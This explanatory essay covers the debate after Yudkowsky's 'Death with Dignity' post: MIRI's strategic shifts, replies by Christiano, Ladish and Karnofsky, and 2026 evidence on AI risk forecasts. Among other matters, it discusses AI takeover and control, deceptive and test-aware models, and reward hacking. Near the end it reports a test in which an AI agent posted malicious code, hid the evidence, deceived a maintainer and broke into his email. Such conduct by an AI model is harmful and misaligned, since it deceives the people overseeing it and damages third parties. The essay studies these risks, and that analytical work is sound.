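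A commenter under the update questioned the premise that research was too slow. The commenter estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original line of attack on alignment, and that many of them started from similar assumptions. Late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought carried light, and then Einstein made rapid progress with different concepts. The example shows that a stalled field can advance suddenly, but MIRI was worried about a deadline, and the example gives no reason to expect a sudden advance before one.

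MIRI followed part of Thiergart's advice. By May, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (MIRI, 2024) ranked technical governance research, on questions such as how to verify a halt, above alignment research among MIRI's priorities. A month later, MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that it was parting ways with its agent foundations team, which had outlasted the 2017 programme. MIRI's leaders had considered keeping the team as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella. Bensinger explained that they no longer had enough hope in the work to keep supporting it, though he was glad it existed. One commenter was surprised, since a pause in AI development is useful only if somebody uses the extra time to solve the problem.

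### How MIRI has told the story since

MIRI's *2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) places the organisation's retreat from alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and the start of its turn to communications and governance in 2023. The April 2022 post therefore came between two strategies. MIRI's spending fits this timeline. Between 2019 and 2023, its yearly spending was highest in 2020, at $7.7 million, and lowest in 2022, at $5.4 million.

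*MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (MIRI, 2025) simplified the history by describing technical research as MIRI's main focus "from 2000 to ~2022", followed by a pivot to raising the alarm. But Bourgon had written in 2024 that MIRI spent roughly 2006 to 2012 mainly building communities concerned with clear thinking and existential risk, and made agent foundations its focus only in 2013. The end date is also imprecise, since Yudkowsky and Soares had withdrawn their main efforts from the 2017 programme by December 2020.

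In 2026 MIRI stressed continuity instead. A researcher wrote on its updates page, in a piece that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed, that MIRI had been warning about extinction from superintelligent AI for over two decades. This is compatible with a recent pivot, because most of the earlier warnings were meant for people who might do technical work, and the newer ones are for politicians and the general public.

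MIRI's later work supports Bensinger's denial that it had given up. By the end of 2025 MIRI had a communications team of about seven and a governance team that had drafted an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (June 2026) introduced a channel for AI news and analysis and reported six new governance papers. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) marked the anniversary of Yudkowsky and Soares's bestselling book with a giveaway of copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

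### The dispute over a postmortem

MIRI had changed direction, but some people who had followed it for years thought it had never properly explained its earlier failure. Benjamin Hoffman, who writes as Benquo, raised this in *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* (July 2025), a post about a moderation dispute on LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky had published "Death with Dignity". He argued that Yudkowsky's post should have been a "halt, melt, catch fire" moment, the forum's phrase for stopping everything and questioning one's basic assumptions. When a commenter asked what he meant, he said there should have been open-minded discussion of what had gone wrong, "not just a pivot".

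Hoffman saw a failure that went beyond the research programme. He argued that the movement Yudkowsky had helped create had mainly produced OpenAI, whose founding Yudkowsky considered catastrophic, and a safety profession Yudkowsky largely distrusted. In Hoffman's view, if a movement gets nearly the opposite of what it wanted, its members should find out why before they try something else.

One commenter replied that MIRI had changed, since after 2022 it was much more willing to criticise AI companies. Hoffman answered that nobody would learn anything from the change unless MIRI also examined why it had been so accommodating before. The commenter assumed that MIRI had done this in private and thought the results mattered more than a public explanation. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that he had spent hundreds of hours, perhaps more than a thousand, on this kind of retrospective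 work or on calling for it. Hoffman said he wanted explanations of the failures rather than complaints about them. The April 2022 post had led at least one reader to stop believing that MIRI was working on a plan to solve the problem, and to feel obliged to take personal responsibility for it.

Wei Dai (2025), who had been arguing against MIRI's plans since 2004, made a more specific case that December in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. He took MIRI's plan of about 2013 to be building a world-altering "Friendly AI", an AI with good values, and argued that people could have known at the time that it was a bad plan even if alignment was easy. He therefore denied that the plan had been a sensible gamble on alignment being easier, as MIRI's decision to abandon its research because of the difficulty might suggest. In his view, a small team could never be sure that it had found every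 hidden problem, so it would either never dare to switch the system on or do so recklessly. It would also have relied on its own contested theory of ethics and gained enormous power that most people would not have trusted it with. He added that the plan encouraged rivals such as DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race.

Habryka asked how far this had ever been MIRI's main plan. He had talked with its researchers for several hours a week for about a decade, and had understood the plan as making technical progress, building a public research field and improving the judgement of important decision-makers. He knew less about the years of secret research. In his view MIRI did "halt, melt, and catch fire" when that research failed, whereas Hoffman said it had not. Both can be right if MIRI rethought its plans in private, since Hoffman wanted a discussion that others could join.

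Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, remembered internal discussions about using AI to melt all GPUs, the chips used to train AI, so that nobody else could build a dangerous system. She thought it was unclear whether MIRI expected to do this itself or only wanted somebody to. After talking to her and Habryka, Wei Dai removed a phrase about taking over the world from his description of the plan. He still maintained that MIRI had intended to build the AI. There is good evidence for this from MIRI's early years, including Yudkowsky's own statements, but the intention is much less clear by the time of the 2017 programme. In an older strategy statement that Bensinger quoted in 2022, MIRI planned to share its insights with whichever developers were leading.

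Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who was partly playing devil's advocate, replied that nobody had thought the plan was good. He said its defenders thought the alternatives were worse, so listing its faults couldn't show that it was the wrong choice. Wei Dai's alternative was to delay AI and use the time to raise human intelligence, for instance through embryo selection. Byrnes expected more geniuses to speed up dangerous AI as much as alignment. He also doubted that DeepMind's founders had been racing MIRI, since they probably never expected it to build anything powerful.

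His point about alternatives is fair, but MIRI's leaders have since moved much closer to Wei Dai's position. By January 2024 Yudkowsky and Soares thought humanity should not attempt alignment before enhancing human minds, while MIRI campaigned for a halt. Habryka had also come to see human enhancement as much more promising than many people in the earlier debates had thought. If those arguments were available before 2013, MIRI has reason to ask why it did not act on them, and the difficulty of alignment explains only part of that.

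A potential donor commenting on the 2025 fundraising post asked which of MIRI's projects had succeeded, which had failed, and what the failures showed about future ones. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, rated agent foundations and the book as clear successes. The employee called the research push "of 2020/2021", probably the programme that began in 2017, the right bet even though it had produced essentially nothing. The employee's lessons were that projects need an owner with a clear vision and that smaller, clearer projects succeed more often, with an apology that this felt "sort of useless". The employee did not explain why the 2017 programme had failed, which Soares had also been unable to say in December 2020.

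## Objections to the framing and the odds, and the evidence since

Readers who disliked "Death with Dignity" often treated two independent objections as one. They said that aiming at dignity would sap people's motivation, and that humanity's chances were much better than Yudkowsky thought. Paul Christiano, whose research Yudkowsky had dismissed in the post, agreed that people facing bad odds should try to raise the log odds of success, but he disputed many of Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking the odds so low.

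### Whether dignity motivates anyone

A commenter called AI_WAIFU replied that aiming at dignity amounts to giving up. Yudkowsky had already rejected that reading in the post. The objection still has some force, because he offered the idea as help with a feeling, and defining the phrase doesn't change how it feels.

Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, made the same complaint at length. When he searched for "dying with dignity" online, the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their own lives. He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose by playing safe, and does better by working out which draws could still win the game (the "outs") and planning for one of them. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's, but with a different mood.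 He wanted to keep hoping for a glorious future while admitting that it was unlikely.

Some readers took the post badly. One wrote that it had brought them to tears and guessed that such thoughts seriously hurt 10% to 40% of AI safety researchers. A climate activist replied that despair had become a primary threat to their movement, which now ran trainings to deal with it and had found that people can keep going without optimism. Ladish had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher who had lost some motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail.

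The post pushed other readers towards the problem, including the one who stopped trusting MIRI to have a plan. Another asked what anyone could do besides independent alignment research. A commenter challenged this reader to name five or six ways an AI safety conference could do harm, liked the answers, and suggested that the reader try building the movement.

All of this evidence comes from people who chose to speak up, and nobody counted how many readers worked harder or less hard afterwards. But the same text clearly affected different people in opposite ways, which supports Bensinger's reply to the critics that people need different framings. Ladish largely agreed, and was very confident only that dignity was a bad framing for himself. Still, Yudkowsky had published his framing under MIRI's name, and he could not limit its readers to people whose temperament suited it. *MIRI's Death with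 Dignity but in 80 seconds*, a sympathetic summary, acknowledged that a lot of the community thought the original post was bad.

### Whether playing to one's outs assumes too much

Playing to one's outs sounds much like what Yudkowsky had warned against, which was adopting a convenient assumption and then living as if it were true. Ladish told readers not to stake everything on one unlikely scheme. He knew of no outs himself, and said that anyone in that position should start by looking for some. He also distinguished an improbable assumption that is merely comfortable from something that has to work if anyone is to survive. He argued that a successful plan will probably need several things to go right, so a person can reasonably work on one of them while doubting that the others will happen in time.

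The distinction is sound when the thing really is necessary. Suppose survival requires both a way to align AI and enough delay to use it. Someone working for the delay isn't assuming that alignment is easy, and the work is useful whichever method succeeds. But a scheme that helps only if AI systems turn out to be naturally obedient relies on the assumption Yudkowsky warned about. Christiano added that even if alignment turns out to be easy, people who bet on a particular way for it to be easy will probably have picked the wrong one.

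Commenters pointed out that nobody knows all of humanity's outs the way a Magic player knows what is in the deck, so a person who plays to the ones they can think of may ruin others without noticing. One commenter imagined a hundred people doing this without shared leadership, often at cross-purposes. Another worried that a harmful plan is much easier to invent than a successful one, so a few reckless readers could outweigh many sensible ones. Ladish replied that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The example is not very reassuring, since the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

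Yudkowsky's warning doesn't apply to the advice as Ladish wrote it, but only because Ladish's qualifications make it the same as Yudkowsky's own advice to see the situation accurately and prepare for luck. Readers will remember the phrase longer than the qualifications. One commenter argued that "dignity" helps people compare plans, which is a better defence of the term than its tone. Even when every plan seems to leave humanity with a 0% chance, people may still be able to tell which of two is more dignified. That is useful to someone who shares Yudkowsky's estimate, but much less useful to someone who thinks the odds are close to even.

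### "AGI Ruin" and Christiano's reply

In the April post, Yudkowsky said little about why alignment was so hard. He gave his reasons in June in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a long numbered list that he called poorly organised but "marginally more dignified" than publishing nothing.

He said he would accept a powerful, useful AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought alignment was possible in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But in his view they had to succeed without the textbook, and on the "first critical try", because a misaligned system that was capable enough would leave nobody alive to correct the mistake. They also had a time limit, since he expected five more groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first group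 gaining that ability. He wrote that either condition alone would make the problem terribly hard by historical standards.

As in the September discussion, Yudkowsky doubted that good behaviour taught while mistakes were harmless would last once mistakes were fatal. He also argued that some problems won't appear until the system is very capable. His example was an AI that behaves better on the surface in order to deceive its programmers. If that problem appears at about the average time, around half of the others will appear after it.

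Christiano (2022) replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that AI systems had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, that this might happen abruptly, and that the world might respond badly even if everyone saw the danger. In 2019 he had thought humanity was as likely as not to rise to a new challenge of this size, but the COVID pandemic had made him less confident. His disagreements, mostly stated without argument, were about whether people could still solve the problem.

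He accepted that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they can learn from failures before then. Researchers could study deception in weaker systems, for example, and see which remedies worked. He thought this made the scientific problem much more ordinary than Yudkowsky supposed. It did not make institutions any safer, because companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, and nothing forces them to learn from earlier failures in time.

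Christiano also expected AI systems that could double the pace of AI research to greatly speed up alignment research, and to arrive before any system that could easily overpower humanity. He expected developers to keep training their systems as capability rose, with no single large jump from harmless to dangerous. And he thought people could check an AI's research proposals, because in nearly every field checking work is much easier than producing it. If he is right about checking, Yudkowsky's argument that humans could never safely use an AI's designs is much weaker, though people in most fields don't have to check work by an author who is trying to fool them.

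To Christiano, Yudkowsky's confidence seemed to rest largely on his own failure to solve alignment. Christiano objected that society had spent very little effort on the problem in total, and he thought MIRI would also fail at most of the problems that established fields solve routinely. Soares could not rule out poor execution as the reason the 2017 programme failed, so that failure is only weak evidence that alignment is close to impossible.

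Christiano didn't offer a probability of survival, and said that people mostly didn't know how hard the problem was. But he thought traditional political efforts to restrict powerful computers had a much better chance of succeeding than Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving by any means. MIRI itself later came to favor political efforts.

Critics also questioned whether Yudkowsky's forecasts deserved trust. Christiano recalled that Yudkowsky had wrongly expected physicists to be mistaken about the Higgs boson, and had expected advanced AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay made public because of the April post, argued that dramatic and confident beliefs about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and that the older ones had turned out wrong. This is a good reason not to accept his probability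 on his authority alone, but it doesn't answer the argument about the first critical try, which readers can judge for themselves.

Four years later, Christiano's forecasts looked better than Yudkowsky's, but not by a wide margin. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* pointed out that the methods that aligned GPT-3 don't need to work on a model several generations later, as long as developers can manage each step between. The sharp jump that Yudkowsky expected had not happened, although companies were already using AI heavily in AI research. One commenter there put Christiano only somewhat ahead of Yudkowsky, noting that Christiano had lost a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano had also told this commenter that he now gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

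### Karnofsky's case for luck

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that humanity could survive without much dignity. He imagined a scenario in which the groups working on AI risk barely grew and made no surprising discoveries, and he still put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10%. He called the scenario hand-wavy and said many people would find it unrealistic.

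In his scenario, AI systems of roughly human ability turn out to be fairly easy to align. Companies train some of them as watchdogs that argue against other systems, and attack their own models before release to find faults. They might also train systems on their internal states, although this could teach the systems to disguise those states. Once safe systems greatly outnumber dangerous ones, the safe systems could find a better method of alignment, demonstrate the danger clearly enough to win strict regulation, or make computers so secure that even very capable AI can't escape.

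Karnofsky considered three main reasons this might fail. AI might quickly become much more capable than its supervisors, it might be hard to build a human-level system without dangerous ambitions, and a few misaligned systems might defeat many aligned ones. He thought each was less than 50% likely, but if each had a 40% chance and they were independent, there would be only about a 22% chance that all three were false. That is still far from zero, and he needed to show only that near-certain doom was unjustified.

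He thought most successful human efforts, including the eradication of smallpox, look like a "dumpster fire" from close up. If AI is similar, modest improvements in research, security, regulation and public relations could all matter. Someone who believes that only a miracle can help will mostly try to buy time or find brilliant researchers instead.

One part of Karnofsky's scenario has become less accurate. He was reassured that leading models in 2023 learned mostly by imitating human text and received only a little reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for its results. He guessed that this would change for the worse, and it did. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has since described companies extending reinforcement learning from mathematics contests and programming to many other tasks. This gives a system more chances to get rewarded for fooling whoever assigns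 the reward.

### Christiano in November 2026

Christiano is now much more alarmed in public. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported that in Toronto in November he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", by which he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals and running the world. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quoted him as saying that a person trying to stop them would be about as effective as one individual trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

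In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk for the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reported that his three-year figure applies if AI companies take no proactive steps.

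These numbers put Christiano much closer to Yudkowsky on urgency, but they do not lead to Yudkowsky's conclusion, since even a 50% risk of takeover leaves humanity in the steep middle of the curve, where good work helps most. The risk also depends on what companies do. Christiano wanted them to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft, because a company that could not might later find it too dangerous to slow down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now."

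As in 2022, he hoped that AI systems would solve alignment as they became more capable. But he told Patel that no single current approach had better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. His hope now depends on AI doing the alignment work during the same rapid advance that makes it dangerous.

### The post's predictions so far

Yudkowsky had written that in the end "nobody's going to listen" to the people who understood the danger. This was wrong as a prediction about public opinion, and the public's response had surprised MIRI by 2024. Yudkowsky wrote a 2023 article in *Time* calling for a halt after friends told him that people outside the technology industry might well support one. "Maybe I assumed incorrectly," he said the next day. The article was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and Senate leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their p(doom).

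Polls from 2026 point the same way. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view and only 8% thought development was too slow. In a September poll by Quinnipiac, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. People with that concern may not support a worldwide halt. Yudkowsky had also said that listening wouldn't be enough, because a less careful company would build the dangerous system a little later. It is not yet clear whether he was right about that.

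He also predicted that managers who were warned would find sensible reasons to continue. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a partial counterexample. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. When it resumed, it kept frontier training off the live internet and had a central system that could halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

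So OpenAI, a leading company, did stop for a safety reason despite the competition. But its situation was easier than the one Yudkowsky described. The managers in his scenario had only a doubtful sign of bad intentions and knew of no remedy, whereas OpenAI had seen a definite failure and could respond with better containment. Containment also doesn't change what a model is trying to do. An eleven-day pause is too short to show whether a company would wait months or years for a solution that nobody has.

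A harder test may be under way. On 24 November, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to control in tests. Some thought they could fix the problem, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Management has received the warnings, much as Yudkowsky imagined, but has not yet clearly accepted or overridden them.

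His prediction about interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, looks better. He expected it to provide at most a "highly speculative warning" of deception. Christiano had called him unreasonably pessimistic about the field, but the available evidence from 2026 is closer to Yudkowsky's view. One commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argued that Anthropic's checks for misalignment depended heavily on its models not yet being able to hide it, and that the company's own reports showed confidence falling. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that no other method could yet fully replace reading that reasoning. Dependable interpretability tools would have made the loss of visible reasoning much less serious.

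Yudkowsky did not foresee how much people would learn by watching what AI systems do. Christiano described an institute test in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Field, the agent then hid the evidence, had a second agent pose as an ordinary user to win over the software's maintainer, and broke into the maintainer's email. People could see that something had gone wrong without reading the model's internals. The case supports Christiano's claim that researchers can study deception before it becomes fatal. But *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and adjust what they do, so a clean test result is becoming weaker evidence that a system is safe.
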